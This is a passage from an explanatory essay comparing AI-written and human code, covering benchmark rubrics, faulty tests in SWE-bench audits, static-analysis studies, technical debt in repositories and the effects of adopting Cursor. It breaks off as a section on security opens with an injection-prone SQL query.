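In such a rubric for the shop's new weight band, the blockers might be correct prices for every parcel, at home and abroad, and no edits outside the pricing file, worth 3 points each. Keeping each price in a single place might be worth another 3 points and clear names 1, but neither would be a blocker. The table version would earn 10 out of 10. The branch version would earn 6 if the programmer makes both edits and 0 if the programmer forgets the foreign one. A test-based reward would give the table version and the correct branch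 version the same score.

Lu and colleagues give a real example from a C++ project. The task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and to use it wherever the program issues a warning. Some warnings run over several lines. Shortened, the two ways of handling them look like this:

```cpp
// what the rubric requires
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";

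// what Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both print the same text in the same place, so an ordinary test can't tell them apart. But if the project later decides to send warnings to a log file, a programmer working with the first version only has to change `LOG_WARNING()`. In the second version, that change sends only the first line of each warning to the file, and the rest still goes to the screen until someone finds every leftover `std::cerr`. Much of a model's score depends on which criteria the maintainer treats as blockers. The maintainer made this criterion a blocker, so the second version scores 0, but another maintainer might have treated it as a point of style and merged the patch with a comment.

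### What the scores mean

At its launch in June 2026, FrontierCode had three nested sets of tasks. Extended contained all 150, Main the hardest 100 and Diamond the hardest 50. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. Assuming the same settings were best on all three sets, it scored about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and about 87% on the easiest 50. Lu and colleagues put the 13.4% first, which is accurate but covers only the hardest third of the benchmark.

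Scores from different versions aren't comparable either. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by a research institute that tracks AI benchmarks, the second version reports only Main and Extended and gives a zero to any run that looks up the solution on the internet. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in late October, introduced another set of tasks. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and there are 43% more blockers. The same models do worse on it:

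| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

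The gap between the best and worst models is less than 11 points on version 1.1 and almost 28 points on version 2.0, where SWE-2 falls from third place to sixth. The models' ranking on mergeable code therefore depends partly on the tasks, at least below the top two.

The 45.5% is an average score, and the share of patches that a maintainer would merge could be a good deal higher. It can't be lower, because no solution earns more than 100%. If half the solutions met every blocker and earned 91% each, and the rest earned zero, the average would be 45.5%. It would be about the same if two-thirds met every blocker and earned 68% each.

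A low score isn't necessarily a sign of poor design either. The new version gives particular weight to what Cognition calls thoroughness, which includes fixing a bug everywhere it occurs even when the description mentions only one place. The half-finished tariff edit would fail on thoroughness. That is a failure of correctness, though duplicated code makes it more likely.

FrontierCode comes closer than SWE-bench to what a maintainer would ask of a patch, but there are reasons for caution. A language model grades the criteria for code quality, and such judges have so far agreed poorly with people. Cognition's developers and researchers check every rubric and try to find bad solutions that pass and unusual good ones that fail, which should help. But outsiders can't repeat these checks, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them. The launch post also gives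 two inconsistent accounts of its main accuracy figure, describing 81% in one place as a reduction in how often bad solutions are accepted, compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as a reduction in both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, compared with "other leading benchmarks".

Lu and colleagues also don't report how human contributors would score, so there is no baseline like METR's 68%, and it is hard to say how far 45.5% falls below a good human patch. Even merged code often needed changes before it could serve as the reference solution. The two differ in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle errors in the merged code.

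### When tests reject good code

Tests can also be too strict. Suppose the shop merges the table version with the new band, along with a test that calls `base_price(7)` and expects 10. A correctly edited branch version charges the right amount for every parcel, but it fails the test because it has no function called `base_price`. An agent that sees only the shop's request can't know that it needs a function with that name.

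Benchmarks that take their tests from old pull requests are prone to rejecting correct solutions, because the developer who wrote each test meant it to check one particular solution. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found this problem in at least 59.4% of the tasks it examined. The audit covered 138 tasks that models often failed, or 27.6% of the benchmark, according to the news site The Decoder. That means at least 82 tasks, about 16% of the full 500, had tests that reject correct solutions.

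This makes recent scores on the benchmark look odd. A system that resolves 97% of the tasks fails only about 15, so it must pass most of the 82 faulty ones, even though their tests reject some correct answers. One likely reason is that the answers were in the models' training data. Zheng, Lin and colleagues quote an example from OpenAI's account of the audit, in which Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and the human fix from only the task's identification code. A model that has memorized the original patch can also reproduce the names that the tests require.

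OpenAI at first recommended Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* instead. This newer benchmark also takes its tasks from the history of real projects and grades patches with the same two kinds of tests, but its tasks are longer, and experts write a description and a list of requirements for each. Its public codebases have licences that make model developers less likely to train on them. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

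OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, this time of SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them under a researcher's supervision, and five experienced engineers examined each one separately. The first method found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the second found 249 (34.1%), from which OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The faults fall into four groups:

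- Overly strict tests demand details of the solution that the description doesn't mention.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes.
- Misleading descriptions point the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject.

The 30% includes tasks with low-coverage tests, which accept bad code, so it isn't the share of tasks that reject good code. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. People may be better at noticing what a test fails to check, although the two groups also differed on other categories.

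OpenAI sells models ranked on these benchmarks, and broken tasks are a convenient explanation for a model's failures. But the audit also found tests that overstate models' abilities, and OpenAI withdrew its own recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a result. The estimate could also be too low, since nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

OpenAI found faulty tests more often than the check in METR's study, where tests had wrongly rejected work on only one issue in 27, because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that strong models kept failing, and faulty tests are more common among such tasks. METR's failing patches came from a pilot and a secondary check, and many of them were probably just wrong. METR's main result would also hold if the tests were somewhat too strict. If 57 of 100 attempts pass, as in the study, maintainers would reject about 25 of those 57 after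 the correction. For wrongly rejected patches to offset that, more than half of the 43 failures would have to be good enough to merge.

The two errors don't cancel out in training either, because they affect different programs. In the earlier example of a training update, one table version and three branch versions passed, four other programs failed, and each passing program had an advantage of +1. If the hidden tests call `base_price` directly, the three branch versions also fail. The table version's advantage then rises to about +2.65, while the branch versions' advantage falls to about −0.38. Here a faulty test happens to reward the program that is easier to change. If the shop had merged the branch version and written tests around its structure, the same fault would have pushed the model toward branches instead.

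## What do static analysis and structural checks find in passing code?

Unlike METR's four maintainers, a static analyser can apply the same rules to thousands of programs, which makes it practical to compare code that models and people write for the same tasks. The result of the comparison depends heavily on which rules the analyser applies.

### Code smells in model and human solutions

*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* compares Java programs by four models with reference solutions to the same tasks. The tasks come from textbooks and from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Textbook authors wrote some of the reference solutions, and the rest are answers that other programmers had rated highly. All four models produced more code smells than the references:

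| Model | Increase in smells over the reference solutions |
|---|---|
| Falcon | 42% |
| Gemini Pro | 62% |
| ChatGPT | 65% |
| Codex | 85% |

On average, the models produced about 163 code smells for every 100 in the references. Implementation smells, which concern the code inside a method, increased by 73%, and design smells, which concern how classes are organized, increased by 21%. These averages imply that about four in five smells in the references were implementation smells, so the total mostly reflects problems inside methods. The increase was larger on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as object-oriented programming.

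The baseline is demanding. The reference code comes from textbooks, which are written for readers to learn from, and from highly rated answers, which have usually been ranked above several others, so ordinary production code would probably have more smells. The models are also old. As far as is publicly known, developers made little use of test-based rewards in training that generation, so these smells are more likely to come from pretraining than from those rewards.

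### Do models that pass more tests write cleaner code?

Kadam cites a preprint by Sonar that found "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing solutions. Sonar has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells SonarQube, a tool for checking code that already passes its tests. Kadam gives Sonar's data less weight than academic studies because industry data of this kind has weaker methodological guarantees.

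Kadam's own comparison seems to contradict Sonar's finding. It covers thirteen models that were current in October 2026, with no special prompting or revision. Pass rates on recent programming-contest problems correlated at −0.96 with maintainability issues per thousand lines, so models that solved more problems tended to write code with fewer issues per line. Pass rates also correlated at 0.90 with a language model judge's scores for readability and maintainability. Kadam counted the issues with SonarQube too, so the choice of analyser can't explain the disagreement.

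A more likely explanation is that the preprint counted issues only in passing solutions, whereas Kadam scored every program, including failing ones. Suppose that every model's working programs have 16 issues per thousand lines and its failing programs, which are about as long, have 33. A model that passes 70% of its tasks then averages 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 33, or about 21, and a model that passes 22% averages about 29. Kadam measured almost exactly these averages for Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, so the two models could have this gap even if their working code were equally clean.

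This probably accounts for only part of the correlation. Kadam counted the issues on other tasks, where the two models' pass rates may well be closer. The rates are 96% and 81% on the extended HumanEval tests, for example. With a gap that small, failing programs would need about 52 more issues per thousand lines than working ones to produce the same difference, which seems implausible.

The ranking also depends on what is counted. Kadam gives detailed results for four of the thirteen models:

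| Model | Contest problems solved | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per function | Judge's score (1–5) | Programs with at least one issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 21.4 | 7.7 | 4.30 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28% | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 | 82% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 23% | 28.9 | 9.7 | 3.96 | 83% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22% | 29.2 | 10.7 | 3.55 | 86% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is the best of the four on every quality measure except the last, where it is the worst. That measure comes from a different set of tasks and is not adjusted for program length, even though longer programs have more chances to contain an issue.

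The issue counts agree with human opinion to some extent. Kadam rated 440 programs by hand without seeing the automatic scores, and programs with more issues tended to get lower ratings (a correlation of −0.81). The comparison is good evidence that stronger models produce tidier code on short tasks, but weaker evidence that their passing code is tidier, because nobody separated the passing programs from the rest.

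### Neater style, lower Maintainability Index

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people over a much longer stretch of work. It uses 100 pairs of snapshots from the histories of 68 Python projects. On average, the two snapshots in a pair are 233 days and 71 commits (saved sets of changes) apart. The model starts from the earlier snapshot and has up to 20 rounds to make the code pass the tests of the later one. In each round, one copy of the model, the architect, studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. Another copy, the programmer, changes the code to meet them. Both copies can read the tests but may not run them.

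The benchmark's main score, EvoScore, still depends only on tests. Let aᵢ be the share of the gap in passing tests that the model has closed after round i, with a negative value if fewer tests pass than at the start. Then

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ.

When γ is above 1, EvoScore gives later rounds more weight, on the theory that poor structure will have begun to slow the model down by then. Suppose one model closes 60% of the gap in the first round and makes no more progress in the second, while another reaches 30% and then 80%. The first model scores higher with γ = 1 (0.60 to 0.55), but the second scores higher with γ = 2 (0.63 to 0.60). The second model may have written code that was easier to extend, or it may just have left more of the work until later, so EvoScore is only indirect evidence of maintainability. Most of the 20 models broke a previously passing test at some point in more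 than three-quarters of the tasks, which is a more direct warning sign.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models' code with the human version for the tasks that the models completed. Fifteen of the 20 models scored higher than the human code on Pylint, which checks conventions such as naming and line length. All 20 scored lower on the Maintainability Index and changed fewer lines than people did. Chen and colleagues conclude that models learn explicit local conventions more easily than good overall structure, and that the extra lines in the human versions served to improve quality. Kadam cites another comparison that found a similar pattern, with the models' code shorter but more complicated than human solutions.

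However, the set-up could produce this result even if the models were good at design. People had months to do whatever the project needed, including refactoring and adding features that the tests don't cover. The models were told to make only necessary changes and not to widen the scope, so a model that followed its instructions would leave awkward old code alone and produce a smaller patch.

The index also depends heavily on size, which may have favoured the human code. If Chen and colleagues computed it for each file, splitting a file into two equal halves without changing any lines raises each half's score by about 15 points (5.2 × ln 2 + 16.2 × ln 2). A project that split its large files during those months would therefore tend to score higher than the model's code, even if the project's code became no easier to work with.

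### Checking one design decision at a time

In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) check one particular design decision in each task rather than giving the code a general score. They wrote 21 small C++ codebases, each with a request that a programmer can meet either maintainably or with a shortcut. The model sees the code and the request, but the request doesn't hint at the design. Hidden tests check the program's behaviour, then a structural probe, a script that inspects the source code, checks the design.

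In one case, the codebase needs a function called `add`. The first request asks for it to work on whole numbers (`int`), the second adds two types of decimal number, and the third adds very large whole numbers (`long long`). Here are the two main ways to do it:

```cpp
// one function for each type
int       add(int a, int b)             { return a + b; }
float     add(float a, float b)         { return a + b; }
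double    add(double a, double b)       { return a + b; }
long long add(long long a, long long b) { return a + b; }

// one function for every type
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

Both versions pass all the tests, but the first fails the probe, which requires a generic function like the second and allows at most one definition for a specific type. Zhu and colleagues tested 23 configurations, each a model used either directly or as an agent, and 17 wrote the first version. If the project later needs unsigned numbers, somebody has to add a fifth function to that version, while the second version's template already handles them.

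The template isn't better for every future change. Suppose a caller adds two signed 8-bit integers, 100 and 100. With the explicit list, C++ picks the `int` function and returns 200. The template returns a signed 8-bit result, which can't hold 200 and normally comes out as −56. A maintainer could reasonably prefer the explicit list, just as the shop would have preferred the branch version if it had set one foreign price by hand.

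The 23 configurations and 21 cases give 483 outcomes. The code passed both the tests and the probe in 175 of them, and passed the tests but failed the probe in 64. Those 64 are 13% of all outcomes, but 27% of those in which the code passed the tests. Three cases, including `add`, account for 48 of the 64, so the share depends as much on the choice of cases as on the models. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, as its table of results by case has only 32 of these outcomes instead of 64, with 13 instead of 17 for `add`. Using the table's total would reduce the 27% to about 15%.

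The best configurations passed both checks in 12 of the 21 cases. Configurations passed 53.5% of the cases with a single request but only 20.6% of those with several requests in a row. The failures include code that didn't compile or didn't work, so the drop doesn't reflect design alone. The agents could read files but not run anything, a handicap they wouldn't normally have. Each configuration attempted each case once, and the newest models date from early 2026.

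Some of the probes are little more than text searches. In another case, a program already has code that validates search filters, and the task is to accept filters typed on one line, such as `status=open, priority=3`. The maintainable solution passes the text to the existing code. The probe looks for a duplicate validator partly by searching for `std::stoi`, a function that converts text to a number. That search would miss a duplicate that uses a different conversion function, and a harmless use of `std::stoi` could trigger it. Zhu and colleagues reduced the risk by testing each probe on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses, but they can't have anticipated every way of writing the code.

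### Design rules from code review

Whereas Zhu and colleagues set their own standards for good design, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, took theirs from maintainers' discussions of past pull requests. They had a language model pick out design suggestions from the discussions and check whether the project had adopted them. The model then grouped suggestions about the same problem into "design constraints", each with one or more acceptable solutions and the conditions in which they apply. For example, one project might require certain methods to pass errors up to their callers, while another would handle them on the spot. After manual checks, the benchmark had 1,787 constraints for 495 issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Another language model judges whether a patch satisfies them.

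On SWE-bench Verified issues, agents passed the tests 70–76% of the time, but fewer than half of the passing patches satisfied all their constraints. METR similarly found that maintainers would reject roughly half of passing patches, although the two studies define failure differently.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether patches that passed were more likely to satisfy the constraints. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), never exceeded 0.11. Mistakes by the judge would weaken any real association, but probably not enough to hide a strong one. If the judge got one verdict in five wrong at random, and about half the patches satisfied their constraints, a true value of 0.18 would appear as 0.11.

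Yu and colleagues take their main example from Django, a framework for building websites. A database query returned the same record more than once, and an early fix removed the duplicates with `distinct()`. The fix passed the tests and developers merged it, but they later reversed it because it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django supports. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three approaches and chose `Exists()`, which only checks whether a match exists. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, its fix also used `distinct()` and passed every benchmark test.

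This patch is a poor design choice, and it is also wrong on one database. "Design violations" in the study therefore include incorrect code that the tests missed, as METR's rejections did. Agents see the issue but not the reviewers' discussions, so some constraints may be impossible to guess, like those enforced by the overly strict tests in OpenAI's audits.

Yu and colleagues partly addressed this by giving agents the constraints for each issue in advance. The violation rate fell by at most 6.35 percentage points and stayed above 30%. Agents may have trouble applying such rules even when given them, but some of the remaining violations may be mistakes by the judge or come from rules that didn't apply to the patch.

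### Why a lint score can improve while the design doesn't

Ordinary analysers raise false alarms too. In *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code*, by Li and colleagues, two people checked a sample of analyser warnings about generated code. Both confirmed 62.7% of the warnings, and 11.0% were false alarms. Li and colleagues take the checkers' disagreements as a sign that people seldom agree about code smells, but their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.82, which is usually considered high. The study also left out structural smells and naming rules, where opinions are more likely to differ.

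Other warnings are correct by the analyser's rules but irrelevant to the project. By default, Pylint flags lines longer than 100 characters, so code in a project that allows 120 can lose points for following the project's own convention. A model that follows Pylint's default would score higher but might still annoy the project's maintainers. Maintainers in METR's study complained about patches that ignored their conventions. This could explain some of the models' advantage on Pylint in SWE-CI.

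A programmer can clear even a valid warning without fixing the underlying problem. After the shop adds its 10-euro band, the branch version of the shipping program has eight `return` statements, and Pylint by default flags more than six. Its standard score is 10 minus ten times the number of messages per statement, with each error counted five times. In a function of 16 statements, this message lowers the score by about 0.6 points. A programmer can restore those points by storing the price in a variable in each branch and returning it once at the end. The tariff is still in two places, so the next band will still take two edits.

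Kadam observed something similar when four models revised their code in response to analyser warnings. Compared with the best of four separate attempts, chosen with the help of the same analysers, the revised code had 7.5 to 10.5 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines, but its cognitive complexity hardly changed. The judge rated the revised code lower for all four models, by 0.17 to 0.54 points on a scale of 1 to 5.

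## What has happened to duplication and technical debt in real repositories?

Kadam's experiment ended once the models had revised their programs. In a real repository, which holds a project's code and its history, code stays after a maintainer merges it, and other people have to work with it. Programmers call the future work created by shortcuts in the code technical debt. Public GitHub repositories record every commit, so researchers can follow that debt for months. But the history often doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote a given line, let alone how the model was trained, so these studies can't isolate the effect of test-based rewards.

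### Finding the AI-written code

Researchers rely on four kinds of clue:

| Clue | What it identifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Commit metadata, such as a bot's account name or a "Co-authored-by" line | Commits that a coding tool made or helped to make | Code that a person pasted from a chat window, and any human edits within the commit |
| A comment in the code that credits a model | The function or file that the comment describes | Code whose author left no such comment |
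| A pull request that a coding agent opened | The agent's whole proposal | AI help in pull requests that people opened in their own names |
| A settings file for a particular tool | Roughly when a project began to use the tool | Which code the tool wrote |

A typical comment of the second kind, quoted in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), reads "this file contains test cases generated by Copilot".

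Labels that mark code as AI-written are mostly correct. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used labels from commit metadata in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* and confirmed all 99 they could check by hand. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used labels from comments in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* and confirmed those on 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files. Neither check measures how much AI-written code is unlabeled.

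Unlabelled AI code is a particular problem for the human comparison group. Suppose 20% of lines in AI-written code are duplicates, compared with 10% in human code. If 30% of the code in the "human" group is actually AI-written, researchers will measure 13% duplication there, and the gap will shrink from 10 points to 7. Liu and colleagues decided against a human comparison group for this reason. Mao and colleagues used code from before the first sign of AI in each repository, which largely avoids the problem but means comparing code from different periods.

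### Is AI-written code more duplicated?

Mao and colleagues compared 7,471 AI-written files, and 36,855 smaller AI-written units such as functions, with human code from the same repositories. They matched each file or unit with up to two human counterparts of similar length, in the same language and as close as possible in the folder structure. Most measures of structure, including cyclomatic complexity, barely differed between the two groups, but the AI-written files had less duplication. Duplicates made up 14.3% of their lines, compared with 27.6% in the human files. Almost all of the difference came from code that appeared in more than one file.

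Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied 617 pull requests, some by people and some by agents, in the repository of crewAI, a toolkit for building AI agents. An embedding model turned each function into a list of numbers, or vector, so that functions with similar purposes get similar vectors. The redundancy score of a pull request is then

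score = the highest cosine similarity between any new function and any existing function,

where a cosine similarity of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. If a pull request adds three functions whose closest matches in the repository score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, its score is 0.8. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287 and people's 0.153.

The studies disagree partly because they define duplication differently. Mao and colleagues used a text-matching detector, which finds copied code but misses cases where a model has written an existing function again in different words. Huang and colleagues designed their score to catch those cases. The code was also produced in different ways. ChatGPT was the most common tool in Mao and colleagues' data, and a person who pastes in one function from a chat has more opportunity to check what already exists than a person reviewing an agent's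 code.

Neither result settles the question. Mao and colleagues chose their human files partly for being nearby, and files from the same folder often resemble each other. Their result did hold when they kept only one human counterpart for each AI-written file. Huang and colleagues' score is a maximum, so it tends to rise with the number of functions. If each new function had a 10% chance of closely matching an existing one, a pull request with one function would get a high score 10% of the time, and one with five functions would get a high score 41% of the time. Huang and colleagues don't report adjusting for this. Similar functions can also be good design, for example when a toolkit deliberately gives all its connectors the same form.

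Huang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the emotions in review comments on 3,858 pull requests from popular Python projects. Comments on agents' pull requests contained more neutral language, joy and sadness than comments on people's, and less anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Huang and colleagues conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so redundancy builds up unnoticed.

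The data don't establish that, because Huang and colleagues measured emotions across all these projects but redundancy only in crewAI, and they didn't compare reactions to redundant and non-redundant code. Reviewers may instead see little point in getting angry at a bot. To test the explanation, researchers would need to count how often reviewers point out a duplicate when there is one.

### How many problems enter, and how many stay?

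Liu and colleagues collected 302,579 commits by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 repositories, each with at least 100 GitHub stars. They ran static analysers on every changed file before and after each commit, and attributed a new warning to the commit if the warning was on a line the commit had changed. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. The analysers found 484,366 new issues, of which 89% were code smells. The most common was an overly broad exception handler, like the one in the shipping program's defensive fallback.

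These commits also removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they added. However, the method counts an old smell as fixed whenever it disappears, even if the assistant just deleted the function that contained it. If an assistant moves a function with a smell to a distant part of the same file, the method may count one smell as fixed and another as introduced. The near balance is therefore weak evidence of deliberate cleanup, although it does count against the idea that these commits only added smells.

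Liu and colleagues then checked whether each new issue was still in the latest version of its repository. Overall, 22.7% were:

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The oldest issues remain about as often as the newest, though they would be the least likely to remain if developers worked steadily through a backlog. One explanation is that most issues that ever disappear do so within weeks. But the table's rows cover different commits, from periods when people used different tools, so they can't show how any one group of issues aged.

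The 22.7% could be too high or too low. An issue counts as gone even if someone deletes or rewrites the whole file for unrelated reasons. Liu and colleagues also searched every branch of each repository, including side branches where programmers try out changes, so code that was never accepted into the main branch may count as repaired. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that measurement choices like these can determine how well agents' code appears to survive.

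In their accuracy check, Liu and colleagues examined 99 issues by hand, and the accuracy, precision and recall they report imply that 48 of them had survived. That is about twice the overall rate of 22.7%, too large a difference to be chance in a simple random sample of issues. The most likely reason is that they drew the issues from a small sample of commits, which would give less weight to the few commits with enormous numbers of issues. Commits with any issues had 17.5 on average. If the largest batches disappeared especially often, an issue from a more typical commit may have been much more likely to survive than the overall rate suggests.

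Without a human comparison group, even a precise survival rate couldn't show that AI-written code creates more lasting debt than human-written code does. Liu and colleagues cite Tufano and colleagues, who found that code smells in human-written projects also tend to last a long time.

A smaller study began with code that had already been through review. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran SonarQube before and after 1,210 merged pull requests in which agents fixed bugs in Python projects. Adding up their results for the five agents, 190 pull requests (16%) introduced at least one issue. Most of the issues were again code smells:

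- 212 were repeated string literals, the same piece of text written out several times instead of stored once under a name.
- 157 were functions with excessive cognitive complexity.
- 114 were unused function parameters.

Duplicated lines stayed below 3% for every agent, though repeated literals are a mild form of duplication too.

The averages are a poor guide to a typical pull request, because just one of Cursor's 40 pull requests introduced 233 of their 331 issues. The agents did not differ significantly in the number of issues per thousand changed lines, so bigger changes explain most of the apparent differences between them. This study has no human comparison group either. SonarQube flagged no new issues in five out of six pull requests, so the study is better evidence that merged code can contain such problems than that it usually does.

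### What do developers repair?

In Liu and colleagues' examples, the time taken to fix problems varied widely. Claude Code added an exception handler that silently ignored every failure to load a file in ArchiveBox, a web archiving program, and developers fixed it within hours. In another project, a maintainer removed an unused variable the next day in a commit titled "Fix TypeScript linting error". An undefined variable in Firecrawl, a tool for extracting data from websites, took 42 days to fix, even though it caused a crash whenever that part of the program ran. In December 2024, Devin added a web request with no time limit to another project, and it was still there when Liu and colleagues checked.

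Automatic checks may explain part of this pattern. An analyser flags an unused variable immediately, whereas a crash in a rarely used function may not show up until somebody calls that function. So how quickly a problem is fixed can depend more on how visible it is than on how much harm it does.

*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* examined 12,996 messages from commits that later changed AI-assisted code. Developers frequently described refactoring and cleanup, connecting the code to other features or extending it, and fixing bugs. Only some of these changes are repairs. When the shop adds a weight band, a programmer has to edit the tariff whether it is a table or a set of branches, so a count of later edits does not distinguish the two designs.

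Mao and colleagues compared AI-written code with human-written code. In the first week after a commit, both needed about the same amount of further work. Over 30 and 90 days, the AI-written code received more edits from more people, was slightly more likely to need a fix, and took longer to stabilize than the human code. A minority of commits accounted for most of the difference.

This would fit the idea that poor structure causes problems late, but the way the human code was selected could produce the same result. Mao and colleagues took it from periods when the repository's size was stable, to avoid comparing AI-written code with a project's immature early versions. They don't report the same restriction for the AI-written code. Code from a stable period naturally gets fewer later edits, regardless of its quality.

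### What changed when projects adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 repositories that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar repositories that had not. The study identified adopters by their Cursor settings files and treated the first commit of such a file as the date of adoption. It matched the repositories on programming language, age and recent activity to try to separate Cursor's effect from other differences between projects and from changes that all projects go through over time.

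The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose warnings in a project rise from 100 to 150 after it adopts Cursor, while warnings in similar projects rise from 100 to 115 over the same months. The adopter's warnings grew by a factor of 1.5, but they would probably have grown by a factor of 1.15 without Cursor. The estimated effect of adopting Cursor is therefore 1.5 / 1.15, or about a 30% increase in warnings.

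He and colleagues used a more elaborate version because projects adopted Cursor at different times. They first fitted a model to all the months without Cursor:

expected outcome = usual level of the project + trend for that month + adjustments for size, age and activity.

They used the model to predict what each adopter's outcomes would have been without Cursor, then averaged the differences between the real and predicted outcomes. The adjustment for size matters because a growing codebase collects more warnings and more total complexity even if its quality stays the same.

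| Measure | Average change after adoption | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +4% to +58% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | −2% to +17% |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +27% to +57% |

The average for lines added obscures how brief the increase was. Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months, while the increases in warnings and complexity lasted. The estimate for duplication is compatible with no change, so the study gives much stronger evidence that complexity grew than that duplication did.

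He and colleagues also used each project's earlier months to estimate how quality and speed affect each other. More warnings and greater complexity led to fewer added lines later, which suggests that the debt helped to end the initial burst. However, lines added are a poor measure of progress, since a programmer who replaces the branch version of the shipping program with the table version improves the program while adding few lines.

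This is the strongest evidence so far that adopting an AI tool can lower the quality of a whole codebase, because the study follows the same projects before and after adoption and compares them with matched projects that had similar trends beforehand. But a team may adopt Cursor because it is about to build something large, which its past activity would not show. Such plans could explain some of the first month's burst and perhaps some of the added complexity. Hidden use of other AI tools in the comparison group could instead make Cursor's impact look too small.

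The projects were mostly small, with a median of three contributors, and most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. Cursor's agent became the default only in February 2025, and Cursor users could choose between models from several developers. The results therefore show what happened when teams adopted an early version of Cursor, and newer models may do better or worse.

### GitClear's before-and-after figures

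The most widely quoted numbers on duplication come from GitClear, a company that sells code analytics. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that GitClear and GitKraken analyzed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. Duplicated blocks of five or more lines rose by 81%. GitClear's measure of refactoring fell by 70%, and updates to code untouched for over a year fell by 74%. New code also called other functions 35% less often.

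In these figures, programmers add new code more often than they reuse or reorganize existing code. The analysis has no comparison group, so other changes over those years, such as in the mix of projects, deadlines or staffing, could have contributed. Companies that sell tools for measuring code quality also benefit when people worry about it.

Visible AI use probably doesn't explain all of the fall in refactoring or the rise in duplication. LeadDev reports that a quarter of commits are AI-assisted. If those commits were about as large as the others and contained no refactoring, and the other commits hadn't changed, refactoring would have fallen by 25%. For it to fall by 70%, the other commits must also have contained 60% less refactoring. For AI-assisted commits alone to produce the 81% rise in duplication, they would need more than four times the original rate of duplication.

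Unlabelled AI use could close much of that gap, as could AI-assisted commits that are much larger than the rest. People who still write their own code may also have changed their habits, since refactoring seems less worthwhile when a model can quickly write a new version. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, told LeadDev that duplication had recently grown more slowly, which he found encouraging. He had not expected the overall pattern to be so broad, with neglect of old code as well as duplication.

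## Is code that works also secure?

A duplicated tariff takes the shop extra time to update when prices change, while a security fault can expose its customers' data as soon as the program goes online. Ordinary tests often miss such faults because they check the uses a programmer intended, not the unintended ones that attackers look for.

### A query that passes its tests

Suppose the shop lets customers look up their orders by email address:

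```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    query = "SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

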